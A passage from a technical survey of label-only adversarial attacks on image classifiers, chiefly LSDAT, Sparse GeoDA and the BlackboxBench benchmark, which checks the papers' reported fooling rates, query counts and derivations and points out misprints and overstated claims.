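In other controls, hiding the attack's state from the network reduced success to 44%, and giving the network shuffled information reduced it to 48%. Keeping the groups fixed instead of forming new ones reduced success to 21% and raised the median number of changed coordinates from 24.5 to 128. So regrouping matters more than the learned schedule, which is not significantly better than the best fixed rule.

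### Sparse GeoDA

The sparse version of *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) chooses which coordinates to change rather than erasing changes. It starts with GeoDA's ℓ2 attack, which finds a nearby boundary point and estimates the normal to the boundary there. It then ranks the coordinates by the size of their entries in the estimated normal and pushes the top *k* to 0 or 1, whichever leads towards the boundary. A binary search finds the smallest *k* that crosses the estimated flat boundary. This search runs on the attacker's machine and uses no queries.

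GeoDA sorts coordinates by |*n*ᵢ|, which minimizes the total change, or ℓ1 size. Minimizing the number of coordinates changed, or ℓ0 size, requires sorting by |*n*ᵢ|*m*ᵢ, where *m*ᵢ is how far coordinate *i* can move. For example, a coordinate with a weight of 3 that can move by only 0.1 contributes 0.3, while one with a weight of 2 that can move by 0.9 contributes 1.8, but GeoDA would change the first before the second.

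An image that crosses the estimated boundary may still get the correct label, because the real boundary may be elsewhere. Rahmati and colleagues therefore add a margin by moving the estimated boundary farther from the original image. A larger margin fools the classifier more often but changes more coordinates. They tested the attack on ResNet-50 with 350 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. SparseFool is a white-box attack.

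| Attack | Queries | Images fooled | Median share of coordinates changed | Number of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse GeoDA | 500 | 88.44% | 4.29% | about 6,460 |
| Sparse GeoDA | 2,000 | 90.25% | 3.04% | about 4,580 |
| Sparse GeoDA | 10,000 | 91.17% | 2.36% | about 3,550 |
| SparseFool | – | 100% | 0.23% | about 350 |

Esmaeili and colleagues compare LSDAT to these figures, but they are not fooling rates at a fixed ℓ0 bound. The 88.44% includes successes with changes of any size, and half of the changes are larger than 4.29%. If the median covers all 350 images, the fooling rate at a bound of 4.29% is at most 50%, and it could be as low as 38% if all the failures are among the smaller changes.

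With twenty times as many queries, the median change fell by less than half and was still ten times SparseFool's. A noisy estimate of the normal is especially harmful here because the attack relies on identifying its largest entries. Low-frequency probes improve the estimate's overall direction, but they give neighbouring coordinates similar values, which makes the few important ones hard to identify.

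### Why Sparse-RS is not a direct rival

Sparse-RS starts inside the ℓ0 bound, so it doesn't need to reduce the number of changed pixels. It picks *k* random pixels and sets each of their channels to 0 or 1. It then repeatedly swaps some of these pixels for others and keeps the new set if the margin falls. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on. On VGG-16 with *k* = 150, or 0.3% of the pixels, Croce and colleagues report a 100% success rate over the correctly classified images in a sample of 500. The attack took 171 queries on average, with a median of 25.

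Those numbers look far better than any in the RLGPA table, but Sparse-RS received the class scores from each query. With labels alone, it would have no basis for choosing between failed sets and would reduce to random guessing. Zhou and colleagues leave score-based attacks out of their query comparison for this reason.

A label-only attack can still copy the way Sparse-RS starts. An evaluator could draw random sets of *k* pixels, give them extreme colours and count the images on which they fool the classifier within the query budget. This would be the ℓ0 version of the no-feedback baseline for ℓ∞ attacks. Schott and colleagues report a similar noise-only test on MNIST, where noise fooled the ordinary network on 8% of images within 12 pixels and Pointwise fooled it on 81%. On ImageNet, this baseline would show how much of Sparse-RS's speed comes from the classifier's scores and how much from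 using extreme colours inside the bound from the first query.

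## One attack tested under all three norms: the LSDAT experiments

Most label-only attacks suit one norm better than the others, so their fooling rates under ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ depend on the search method as well as the bound. LSDAT, by Esmaeili and colleagues, builds its changes to the image the same way under all three bounds and adapts only the final step to each bound. They published it as a preprint in 2021 and later in a longer journal version.

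### How LSDAT builds a change

LSDAT treats an image as a matrix *X* and splits it into two parts, *X* = *L* + *S*. The matrix *L* has low rank, which means that a few row patterns generate all its rows, so it holds the smooth background. The matrix *S* is sparse, with zeros in most places, and holds edges and other details. Finding the best split exactly is very hard, so Esmaeili and colleagues solve an easier problem:

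$$\min_{L,S}\ \|L\|_* + \lambda\|S\|_1 \quad \text{subject to } X = L + S$$

Here ‖*L*‖\* is the sum of the singular values of *L*, used as a substitute for its rank, and ‖*S*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *S*. A larger λ leaves fewer non-zero values in *S*. The attacker computes the split on their own machine, using no queries.

The attack then works as follows.

1. Pick a second image whose correct label differs from the original's, and split both images. Call the sparse parts *S*ₒ (original) and *S*ₐ (second image).
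2. At step *i*, multiply the difference *S*ₐ − *S*ₒ by α*i*, where α is the step size.
3. Project the result onto the norm ball, which means shrinking or trimming it until it meets the bound.
4. Add it to the original image and query the classifier.
5. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise take the next step, and after a fixed number of steps (two in several experiments) start again with another second image.

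The image sent at step *i* is therefore

$$X_i = X_o + \Pi\big(\alpha i\,(S_a - S_o)\big),$$

where Π is the projection. The change removes fine detail from the original and draws in detail from the second image, whose background plays no part.

LSDAT(R) picks the second images at random. It uses earlier answers only to stop at the first success, so an attacker could prepare every image in advance. This makes it almost a no-feedback baseline, with edges from the second images in place of random patterns. LSDAT(D) first tries second images from a dictionary, a ranked list of those that worked on earlier victims.

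### The three projections

For a change *V*, the projections are

$$\Pi_2(V,\varepsilon)=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|V\|_2}\Big)V, \qquad \Pi_\infty(V,\sigma)_j=\operatorname{sign}(V_j)\min(|V_j|,\sigma),$$

and Π₀(*V*, *k*), which keeps the *k* entries of *V* with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. The ℓ2 projection scales the whole change down, while the ℓ∞ projection cuts each large entry back to σ.

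The journal version wrongly prints the ℓ2 projection with ‖*V*‖₂² in the denominator. With ε = 20, a change of size 40 should shrink to 20, but the printed formula shrinks it to 0.5. At this ε, the formula can't produce a change larger than √20, or about 4.5, and for bounds below 1 it can exceed the bound. This is probably only a misprint, because Esmaeili and colleagues describe the changes from their one-query test at ε = 20 as half the size of changes averaging 39.4, which fits the correct formula.

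With the correct formula, many ℓ2 queries may be wasted. Once α*i*(*S*ₐ − *S*ₒ) is longer than ε, every further step projects to the same image and gets the same label. The one-query test suggests that a single step can reach a bound of 20. In an experiment at ε = 10 with step sizes from 0.1 to 1, smaller steps found smaller changes but took more queries. The fooling rate averaged 48.4% over these settings, close to the 47.6% in the main results, which also suggests that many of the queries are unnecessary. For a fixed ℓ2 bound, one query per second image at the full ε would probably fool the classifier nearly as often.

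The algorithm also has no step that keeps coordinates between 0 and 1. Suppose a coordinate of 0.7 belongs entirely to the original's background, and the second image's sparse part is 0.6 there. With α = 1, the ℓ0 attack sends 1.3 on the first query and 1.9 on the second, and an ordinary image file can't hold either value.

This matters most under ℓ0, where the projection keeps the largest changes and does not limit their size. Esmaeili and colleagues used larger steps for ℓ0 and ℓ∞ because step size cannot break those bounds, but larger steps also push ℓ0 changes farther outside the valid range. Clipping each coordinate to [0, 1] before the query would keep the images valid without breaking any of the three bounds, since it only moves values closer to the original. If the experiments followed the algorithm as printed, some of the reported successes were invalid images.

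### ImageNet results under ℓ2 and ℓ∞

The main tests allowed up to 100 different second images per victim. The table gives fooling rates as percentages, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Network | Bound | HopSkipJump | Bayes Attack | LSDAT(R) | LSDAT(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 ≤ 5 | 6.99 (904) | 20.10 (64) | 23.4 (54) | 25.4 (35) |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 ≤ 10 | 14.76 (887) | 37.15 (64) | 47.6 (42) | 47.6 (39) |
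| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 ≤ 20 | 28.37 (877) | 66.67 (55) | 75.2 (36) | 76.8 (22) |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ ≤ 0.05 | – | 67.48 (46) | 70.0 (31) | 69.4 (29) |
| VGG-16 | ℓ2 ≤ 5 | 10.30 (893) | 24.04 (70) | 30.2 (59) | 32.8 (36) |
| VGG-16 | ℓ2 ≤ 10 | 21.53 (898) | 43.46 (77) | 55.6 (44) | 56.8 (33) |
| VGG-16 | ℓ2 ≤ 20 | 40.82 (893) | 71.99 (49) | 81.0 (34) | 82.4 (15) |
| VGG-16 | ℓ∞ ≤ 0.05 | – | 78.47 (34) | 76.2 (43) | 74.8 (37) |

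Esmaeili and colleagues report a sample of 1,000 correctly classified images, but it appears to have been 500. With 1,000 images, about half of the rates should end in an odd tenth of a per cent. All 16 LSDAT rates in the table end in an even tenth, which would happen by chance about once in 65,000 times. The 76.8% rate for LSDAT(D) on ResNet-50 at ℓ2 ≤ 20 also exactly matches the result of a separately described experiment at that bound, in which the attack succeeded on 384 of 500 images.

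The rates for the other attacks come from the tables of Shukla and colleagues, who drew their own sample of 1,000 photographs and removed those the network already misclassified. Their ResNet-50 rates for Bayes Attack are consistent with 158, 292 and 524 successes out of 786 images. Because the samples differ, a paired test is impossible. On ResNet-50, LSDAT(R) leads Bayes Attack by 10.5 points at ε = 10 and 8.5 points at ε = 20, with margins of error of about 5.5 and 5 points. The 3.3-point lead at ε = 5 could be due to chance. On VGG-16, all three ℓ2 leads exceed the margin of error, though only narrowly at ε = 5.

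Under ℓ∞, LSDAT(R) is 2.5 points ahead on ResNet-50 and 2.3 points behind on VGG-16. Both differences are well within the margin, so the reversal needs no explanation. Esmaeili and colleagues attribute it to VGG-16 extracting richer features, which they say makes the network harder to attack. But LSDAT(R) fooled VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50 at every bound in the table.

The different query caps make the fooling rates a conservative test of LSDAT. Bayes Attack could use up to 1,000 queries per image. In the 384-success experiment, LSDAT used 100 second images with two steps each, so it could make at most 200 queries. If the other ℓ2 runs used the same setting, LSDAT reached higher fooling rates with a fifth of the cap. The average query counts are less informative, because a cap of 200 would keep LSDAT's average at or below 200, whereas some of Bayes Attack's successes may have taken far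 more queries.

The size of LSDAT's lead over the older attacks is less certain. The LSDAT preprint gives Sign-OPT fooling rates of 7.46%, 15.84% and 32.53% on ResNet-50, the same as OPT's except that OPT's first rate is 7.64%. The July 2020 preprint of Shukla and colleagues had printed OPT's figures in the Sign-OPT row, and these were evidently copied with two digits swapped. The final version of that paper corrects the row, with rates about 6 to 11 points higher. LSDAT still leads Sign-OPT by a wide margin, though a smaller one.

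HopSkipJump may also have been stronger than the table shows, since the results in its own paper imply a fooling rate of about 50% at ε = 10, level with LSDAT. The comparison also omits SurFree and Triangle Attack, although both were public when the journal version was last revised in December 2022. The results support the claim that LSDAT beats Bayes Attack at ℓ2 bounds of 10 and 20, but not that it is the best label-only attack.

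### Checking the stated average gains

Esmaeili and colleagues summarise the ℓ2 results as average gains over Bayes Attack. Each recalculated figure below is the mean of the relative changes at the three bounds.

| Claim | Network | Stated | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSDAT(R), higher fooling rate | ResNet-50 | 17.38% | 19.1% |
| LSDAT(R), higher fooling rate | VGG-16 | 31.16% | 22.0% |
| LSDAT(R), fewer queries | ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 28.8% |
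| LSDAT(R), fewer queries | VGG-16 | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| LSDAT(D), fewer queries | ResNet-50 | 47.6% | 48.2% |
| LSDAT(D), fewer queries | VGG-16 | 57% | 57.9% |

The query reductions are about right. The 31.16% gain on VGG-16 cannot be right, because the largest gain at any single bound is 27.9%. These gains are relative. In absolute terms, the average difference in fooling rate is only 7.4 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 9.1 on VGG-16. For ℓ0, the stated gains of "17%" and "21.2%" over GeoDA are in percentage points, so they are not directly comparable with the relative gains for ℓ2.

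### What a single query achieves

Esmaeili and colleagues also allowed LSDAT(R) just one query per victim.

| Bound | ResNet-50, 1 query | ResNet-50, up to 100 second images | VGG-16, 1 query | VGG-16, up to 100 second images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 ≤ 20 | 25.8% | 75.2% | 33.6% | 81.0% |
| ℓ∞ ≤ 0.05 | 26.0% | 70.0% | 25.4% | 76.2% |
| ℓ0 ≤ 1% of coordinates | 24.4% | 60.6% | 21.0% | – |

These are high rates for an attacker who has learned nothing from the classifier. Under the same ℓ∞ bound, DPAttack needed five queries to fool a ResNet-50 on 20.5% of images, though that was a different test and may have used different network weights.

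HopSkipJump and GeoDA cannot work with one query because they must first estimate the decision boundary. Esmaeili and colleagues say the same of other label-only attacks, but the first guess of Bayes Attack is already a complete change within the bound, and so is any fixed pattern of stripes or coloured squares. Those patterns would have been the right comparison, but the preprint instead compares LSDAT with GeoDA, which needs at least ten queries to reach an average ℓ2 distance of 39.4, twice LSDAT's. These distances aren't directly comparable, because GeoDA's average describes misclassified images, whereas three-quarters of LSDAT's single queries fail.

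On ResNet-50, the fooling rates under the three norms are almost equal after one query, but with 100 second images they range from 60.6% to 75.2%. The one-query rate is the average chance of success over all victims, while the later rate depends on how that chance varies between them. More victims are nearly immune under the ℓ0 bound.

In a test on 500 images, with changes limited to 1% of coordinates and two queries per second image, raising the number of second images from 1 to 100 increased the fooling rate from 24.4% to 60.6%. Another 100 doubled the query cap from 200 to 400 but added only about 5 points. If each second image had an independent 24.4% chance of fooling the network on every victim image, ten would be enough to reach 94%. The rate was far lower even with 100, so success depends mostly on the victim image.

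This also explains how LSDAT can compete with Bayes Attack without using feedback, since Bayes Attack gets little information from it. With budgets this small, trying a variety of plausible changes seems to be at least as useful as feedback.

The experiments do not show how much the low-rank and sparse split contributes. Esmaeili and colleagues varied the step size, the dictionary and the number of second images, but they did not replace *S*ₐ − *S*ₒ with the full difference between the two photographs, or with random edges of the same size. Either test would show whether the split is useful or any strong pattern with natural-looking edges would work as well.

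### ResNet-50 under an ℓ0 bound

The ℓ0 comparison used 500 images and GeoDA's sparse version. It covered an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on adversarial examples, which kept 43% accuracy against PGD. The table gives fooling rates in per cent.

| Coordinates changed | GeoDA, ordinary | LSDAT(R), ordinary | LSDAT(D), ordinary | GeoDA, robust | LSDAT(R), robust | LSDAT(D), robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
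| 4.29% | 88.44 | 85.2 | 90.0 | 71.3 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| 3.05% | 82.3 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 60.1 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| 2.36% | 75.2 | 76.8 | 80.1 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 58.1 |
| 1.00% | 47.0 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 36.8 | 44.0 | 43.0 |
| 0.50% | 30.0 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 22.6 | 30.0 | 26.2 |

(Two LSDAT(D) entries, 80.1 and 58.1, cannot be exact, because neither is a whole number of successes out of 500. The preprint also labels both LSDAT columns for the ordinary network "LSDAT(R)". The second is presumably LSDAT(D).)

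On the ordinary network, LSDAT and GeoDA perform similarly at the loose bounds, but LSDAT does better at the tight ones. LSDAT(R) leads by 13.6 points at 1% and by 19.8 points at 0.5%.

The 88.44% for GeoDA in the first row is the success rate that Rahmati and colleagues report for changes of any size. The median size was 4.29%, so the rate within 4.29% cannot exceed about 50%. The same runs rule out a rate of 82.3% within 3.05%. Esmaeili and colleagues may have forced GeoDA to change a fixed number of coordinates, but they do not explain where the other four rates come from. If the original runs are a guide, the table overstates GeoDA's success rates, and correcting them would not remove LSDAT's lead at tight bounds. The missing clipping step casts more doubt on that lead.

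The query counts exaggerate LSDAT's efficiency. The preprint lists 500 queries for GeoDA in every row and between 8 and 32 for LSDAT. The 500 is a setting, because GeoDA takes a total number of queries as input, divides it among its rounds and keeps shrinking the change after the first success. LSDAT stops at the first success, and its average leaves out the failures. With a cap of 200, LSDAT(R) at 1% on the ordinary network would average

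$$0.606 \times 17.6 + 0.394 \times 200 \approx 90$$

queries over all victims. That is about a fifth of GeoDA's total, whereas the published averages suggest one twenty-eighth.

GeoDA is also a weak competitor under ℓ0. In the later RLGPA tests on ResNet-50, Pointwise fooled the model on 68% of images and SparseEvo on 87%, both at 1% of coordinates and with 2,000 queries. LSDAT's 60.6% with perhaps 200 queries is respectable by comparison, but a fair ranking would require testing all three attacks at the same query budget.

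The 0.5% row doesn't match the journal version's discussion of a plot, where Esmaeili and colleagues report that changing 0.5% of the coordinates gives a fooling rate of "more than 35%" with fewer than 200 queries on average. The table lists 49.8% with 24.2 queries. Those figures fall within the stated limits, but "more than 35%" with fewer than 200 queries would be an odd way to describe them. They also report about 90% with fewer than 60 queries at a 5% bound, whereas LSDAT(R) took 12.6 queries at 4.29% in the table. The plot probably comes from runs with different settings, perhaps with smaller steps. Until someone repeats the test, the rate at 0.5% could be anywhere from about 35% to 50%.

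Adversarial training lowered LSDAT(R)'s fooling rate at 1% from 60.6% to 44.0%. On the robust network, LSDAT(R) did slightly better than LSDAT(D). Esmaeili and colleagues attribute this to the changed shape of the decision boundary, which they say makes low-ranked dictionary images less reliable, but the differences are at most 3.8 points and may not need an explanation. Adversarial training lowered GeoDA's rate less than LSDAT's at these tight bounds, which reduced LSDAT(R)'s lead over GeoDA at 0.5% to 7.4 points.

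### CIFAR-10 and Square Attack

The journal version adds an ℓ∞ test on 300 images from CIFAR-10. LSDAT's untargeted fooling rate was 22% higher than HopSkipJump's and 12% higher than Bayes Attack's, and it overtook HopSkipJump with an average of two or three queries. Esmaeili and colleagues do not say whether they removed images the classifier already got wrong. Including them would raise the fooling rate and lower the average query count, because each would count as a success on the first query.

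In the targeted test, LSDAT's fooling rate fell sharply and was only slightly above Bayes Attack's. This is expected because the borrowed edges push the image towards whichever boundary is nearest. Esmaeili and colleagues add that untargeted attacks should work better with more classes, since more boundaries then surround the image.

The LSDAT paper also compares LSDAT with Square Attack, a score-based method that adds random squares of colour. For very small query budgets, it reports higher fooling rates for LSDAT on ResNet-50 at ℓ2 ≤ 5 and ℓ∞ ≤ 0.05, but lower ones on VGG-16 under ℓ∞. It would be notable for a label-only attack to beat a score-based one, but this comparison is rough. Square Attack's rates were read off a plot in its own paper, where the steep start of the curve is hard to read precisely, and the two attacks were tested on different images.

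### Image pools, dictionaries and surrogate models

LSDAT takes both its victims and its second images from ImageNet's labelled validation set. The query counts don't account for obtaining these labelled second images. Esmaeili and colleagues note that an attacker without labels could get each one by querying the target or from another classifier. At worst, this would add one query per second image and raise a cap of 200 queries to 300.

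LSDAT(R) gains little from the labels on ImageNet. A random photograph has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of belonging to the victim's class, so the attacker could skip the check. The labels matter more on CIFAR-10, where the chance is 1 in 10, and a targeted attack needs them. The photographs are more useful than the labels because they resemble the victims in size, framing and subject, and an attacker facing an unfamiliar classifier may have nothing as suitable.

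LSDAT(D) builds its dictionary from earlier attacks. The dictionary has one list for each class and one for all classes together, both ranked by past successes. LSDAT(D) first tries the list for the attacked image's class, then the general list, and then random images. The lists fill up during the test, so the reported average includes the slow early successes. That average is a fair figure for someone attacking hundreds of images in a row. Someone attacking a single image has no dictionary, so the LSDAT(R) figures apply.

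In the 500-image experiment, one second image, which shows keys on a black background, accounted for 46.8% of the 384 successes, with an average of 3.27 queries. The order of the list exaggerates the importance of this image, which Esmaeili and colleagues call universal. An image that succeeds early moves to the top and is tried first on the next victims, so its count includes all the easy victims that other images could also have fooled. It fooled about 180 of the 500 victims, or 36%, compared with 25.8% for one query with a random second image, so it is better than average but not extraordinary.

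The same ranking explains LSDAT(D)'s low query counts. The five best images produced all but 51 of the successes, at about seven queries per success. If the overall average of 21.5 in the main table comes from this experiment, the other 51 took about 115 queries each. With the dictionary, LSDAT reaches the easy successes sooner but gains few new ones. At ℓ2 ≤ 20 on ResNet-50, the dictionary raised the fooling rate by only 1.6 points.

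Esmaeili and colleagues also attacked ResNet-50 using dictionaries built while attacking VGG-16. This further reduced the average number of queries but lowered the fooling rate. Here the average does leave out the queries used to build the dictionaries.

Two further variants replace earlier victims with surrogate models. They rank 200 second images by how often each fools up to four surrogates, and then make one attempt on ResNet-50. LSDAT-ES always uses the top-ranked image, and LSDAT-HYB picks at random from the top eight. Adding surrogates helped when they resembled the target but could hurt when they did not. These experiments limit the change by SSIM, a score of how similar two images look, so their results do not fit into a table of norm bounds.

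LSDAT-HYB had the higher fooling rate, which Esmaeili and colleagues credit to the diversity of the eight images. But the expected success rate of picking one of the eight at random is the mean of their success rates, which cannot exceed the best one. Diversity makes a run of failures on similar victims less likely, but it doesn't raise the expected number of successes. If the result is not due to chance, the image selected using the surrogate models was not the best of the eight against ResNet-50.

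### Does the theory support the direction?

Esmaeili and colleagues argue that, for some second image, *S*ₐ − *S*ₒ is probably the sparse direction closest to the shortest path across the decision boundary. They begin with the ℓ1 ball, the set of changes whose absolute values add up to at most some limit, and correctly note that as it grows, it tends to touch a flat boundary first at a corner. But a corner of the ℓ1 ball changes exactly one coordinate, while *S*ₐ − *S*ₒ changes many, so the argument does not identify it as the closest sparse direction.

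The next assumption is that the boundary is nearly flat in a small region containing both the original and the second image. But two photographs from different classes are usually far apart. HopSkipJump's targeted attack, which starts from such a photograph, was typically still 72 away from the original after 1,000 queries, whereas the bounds here are 5 to 20. The preprint states that the assumption may fail and relies instead on trying many second images. This strategy is reasonable, but it no longer depends on the theory.

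The main derivation optimizes a mixture of the four parts *L*ₒ, *S*ₒ, *L*ₐ and *S*ₐ. The objective favors mixtures that change few coordinates, move in the direction of the second image and end close to it. A heavy penalty on the number of changed coordinates removes the two backgrounds, *L*ₒ and *L*ₐ. The journal version then replaces the remaining coordinate count with ℓ2 norms and concludes that the solution lies on the line from *S*ₒ to *S*ₐ.

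That conclusion follows almost automatically from using squared ℓ2 distances, since the best compromise between staying near one point and getting near another lies on the line between them. It need not hold with the original count of changed coordinates. Adding *S*ₐ without removing *S*ₒ usually changes fewer coordinates than adding *S*ₐ − *S*ₒ, so the penalty would favour leaving the original image's details in place.

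The larger gap in the derivation is that none of the three terms includes the classifier. The mixture would be the same for ResNet-50, VGG-16 or a network that ignored edges, so the derivation cannot show that the direction is close to the shortest path for any of them. This would be easy to measure directly because the weights of both ImageNet networks are public. One could compute the gradient at each victim image and find its cosine similarity with *S*ₐ − *S*ₒ, with the full difference between the photographs, and with a random pattern of edges.

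## Datasets, target models, benchmarks and outside help

LSDAT takes its changes from other photographs, so its fooling rate depends partly on the image collection. The fooling rate of every label-only attack depends on the collection to some degree, because the collection determines image size, classifier accuracy and how far a typical image lies from the nearest decision boundary.

### Three image collections

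| Collection | Contents | Image size | Coordinates | Classes | Images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 | 150 (Rossi) |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 100 (Zhou and colleagues) to 10,000 (Zheng and colleagues) |
| ImageNet | Colour photographs | usually 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 | 50 (Li and colleagues) to 1,000 (Zheng and colleagues) |

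MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so evaluators allow much larger ℓ∞ changes than for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, evaluators commonly draw one validation photograph from each class, which gives 1,000 images.

The classifier mislabels some test images before any attack, and the fooling rate usually leaves those out. Two networks with the same fooling rate can therefore differ widely in accuracy under attack. In the 2025 version of BlackboxBench, the large comparison of black-box attacks by Zheng and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.13% clean accuracy and a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks has 54.53%. If an attack fooled each network on 40% of the images that network labels correctly, the ordinary one would still be right on 45.7% of all images and the other on 32.7%.

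The benchmark's list of clean accuracies for CIFAR-10 appears to contain two errors that would affect this conversion. It gives 60.75% and 62.80% for two adversarially trained networks. These are probably accuracies under attack, because the list gives 89.69% for another adversarially trained network of the same architecture.

In a larger image, tiny changes to more coordinates can add up, so a smaller ℓ∞ change is enough to cross the boundary, but the attacker also has more directions to search. The table applies the earlier flat-boundary formulas to an image at an ℓ2 distance of 3 from the boundary.

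| Image size | Coordinates | Smallest ℓ∞ change that crosses | Cosine with the normal after 100 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.068 | 0.14 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.034 | 0.07 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 0.017 | 0.04 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.010 | 0.02 |

At ε = 0.03, no attack could succeed on this image at the two smaller sizes. Real distances also change with image size, so the table shows only the direction of each effect.

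Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of image size by resizing ImageNet photographs to widths between 32 and 400 pixels and running untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. All the attacks failed much more often on the small images. They explain this by treating small images as a restricted subspace, in which the boundary is farther away. Classifiers also label fewer small images correctly, and the ones they still get right are probably the easiest to recognise and the hardest to attack, which may be a second reason for the failures.

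### Older, newer and hardened networks

VGG and ResNet are older convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of local filters. ConvNeXt is a more recent one. Vision transformers (ViT) split the image into patches and relate each patch to all the others.

Zheng and colleagues ran untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on five ordinary ImageNet networks. Most attacks had more trouble with ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 than with ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception-v3 was about as hard as the newer networks for some attacks, including Sign-OPT. (The text names the smallest ConvNeXt, ConvNeXt-Tiny, as the target, but the list of accuracies has ConvNeXt-Small.)

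Their measure of difficulty is the average number of queries per success divided by the success rate. This can be badly misleading, because the average leaves out the queries spent on failures. Take two invented networks and a cap of 10,000 queries. An attack fools the first on 20% of images with an average of 300 queries, and the second on 90% with an average of 1,400. The ratios are 1,500 and 1,556, so the networks look equally hard. The true cost per success is

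$$\text{average over successes} + \text{cap} \times \frac{1-\mathrm{FR}}{\mathrm{FR}},$$

which is 40,300 queries for the first network and about 2,500 for the second.

The gap between architectures may also depend on how each network was trained. In the ADBA tests, RayS needed fewer queries on average against a vision transformer than against ResNet-50. That ResNet-50 used newer, retrained weights, whereas the 76.13% accuracy in BlackboxBench was measured with the original weights. Evaluators therefore need to report which ResNet-50 weights they used. Duwe and colleagues add that earlier label-only attacks perform inconsistently across networks, which is a reason to test several.

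To explain why some networks are harder to fool, Zheng and colleagues drew flat slices through image space, each passing through three randomly chosen photographs, and coloured each point by its predicted label. For ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the slices were broken into many small regions, and some photographs lay at the edge of several. The newer networks had larger, more continuous regions. The explanation is plausible, but one slice through three photographs is a tiny sample of a space with 150,528 dimensions.

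A newer network can have a low fooling rate under label-only attacks and still be insecure. Zheng and colleagues also attacked ConvNeXt and transformer models with full access to their gradients, and none of the models withstood the attacks. Misclassified images exist close to the originals, but label-only attacks have more trouble finding them.

Adversarial training tends to move the decision boundary farther from the inputs. In BlackboxBench, it lowered success rates substantially, but the successful attacks took about as many queries as on the ordinary network. Adding random noise to each input raised the number of queries but lowered the success rate only slightly or not at all. A defence that mainly raises the number of queries would look much stronger under a cap of 1,000 queries than under one of 100,000.

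### What BlackboxBench measured

BlackboxBench includes 29 attacks that query the target, of which 13 use only labels and 16 use confidence scores. It also has 30 transfer-based attacks. It contains 14,950 evaluations, each of one attack on one network in one setting, and 630 of them are of label-only attacks.

Zheng and colleagues tested the label-only attacks on six CIFAR-10 networks and eight ImageNet networks in four settings: targeted and untargeted, each with an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ bound. Thirteen attacks on 14 networks in four settings would give 728 evaluations. The reported count is lower, which fits their remark that they implemented most, but not all, of the attacks for both norms. None of the settings uses an ℓ0 bound.

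| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ bound | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| ℓ2 bound | 1 | 3 |
| Root-mean-square change at the ℓ2 bound | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Query cap, untargeted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Query cap, targeted | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The ImageNet ℓ2 bound of 3 is tighter than any in the earlier table of ℓ2 bounds and is less than half the CIFAR-10 bound per coordinate. The ℓ∞ bound allows changes with an ℓ2 norm almost four times as large, so one would expect from the bounds alone that the fooling rate would be lower under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞.

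For targeted attacks, the target label had the median score, making it roughly the 500th most likely of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The second-ranked label would be a much easier target, so a targeted fooling rate is hard to interpret without the rule for choosing the label. Zheng and colleagues used the higher query cap because most targeted attacks did not fool the classifier on even one image within 10,000 queries.

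On ResNet-50, an attack called CISA had the highest success rate and used the fewest queries on average in all four settings. RayS was the best of the label-only attacks that search at random without estimating a gradient.

Zheng and colleagues also ran targeted ℓ∞ attacks on defended ResNet-50 models, using up to 100,000 queries. RayS and SFA, which flips the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, succeeded on more than 70% of images against every defence. QEBA and two related attacks succeeded on around 40%, while OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image.

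Zheng and colleagues' result for RayS is hard to reconcile with the *GuidedRay* tests, where targeted RayS succeeded on none of the ImageNet images after 5,000 queries, even with a bound of 0.2. Zheng and colleagues allowed twenty times as many queries, but their bound was almost seven times tighter and some of their networks were hardened. Either the extra queries make a very large difference, or the two tests implemented or scored targeted RayS differently. The ranking of RayS for targeted attacks is uncertain until someone repeats the test.

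### Dependence on budget and bound

Results at a cap of 10,000 queries are little help in judging an attack limited to a few hundred. Zheng and colleagues plotted the mean squared change to the image against the number of queries for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ResNet-50. CISA reduced this change fastest at the start. RayS and SFA also reached small changes quickly, and QEBA and its relatives did well, but OPT and Sign-OPT still had large changes after many queries.

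These curves do not translate into fooling rates because Zheng and colleagues counted a misclassified image as a success at any distance, which kept the success rate at 100% throughout. Mean squared change is also the wrong measure for an ℓ∞ bound. Changing every coordinate by 0.03 gives a mean squared change of 0.0009, and so does changing 1% of the coordinates by 0.3, but the first change meets the benchmark's ℓ∞ bound while the second exceeds it by a factor of ten.

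Zheng and colleagues plotted the success of score-based attacks against the size of the bound. At an ℓ∞ bound of 1/255, the best attack succeeded on 31% of images. At 32/255, all the attacks reached 100% except NES, an early method, which reached 79%. Bounds near either end of this range leave little room for a better attack to succeed more often.

This test excludes label-only attacks on the grounds that they start from a misclassified image and move towards the original, so a fixed distance bound does not apply to them. This reason is weak, because an evaluator can convert recorded distances into fooling rates at any bound, and BlackboxBench itself applies a bound of 0.03 to the same attacks.

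### Stable averages and hard images

To check whether the particular photographs chosen, one per class, had skewed the results, Zheng and colleagues repeated the attacks on five random ImageNet subsets of 1,000 images each. Success rates and average query counts varied little, and the ranking of the attacks stayed consistent with the main results.

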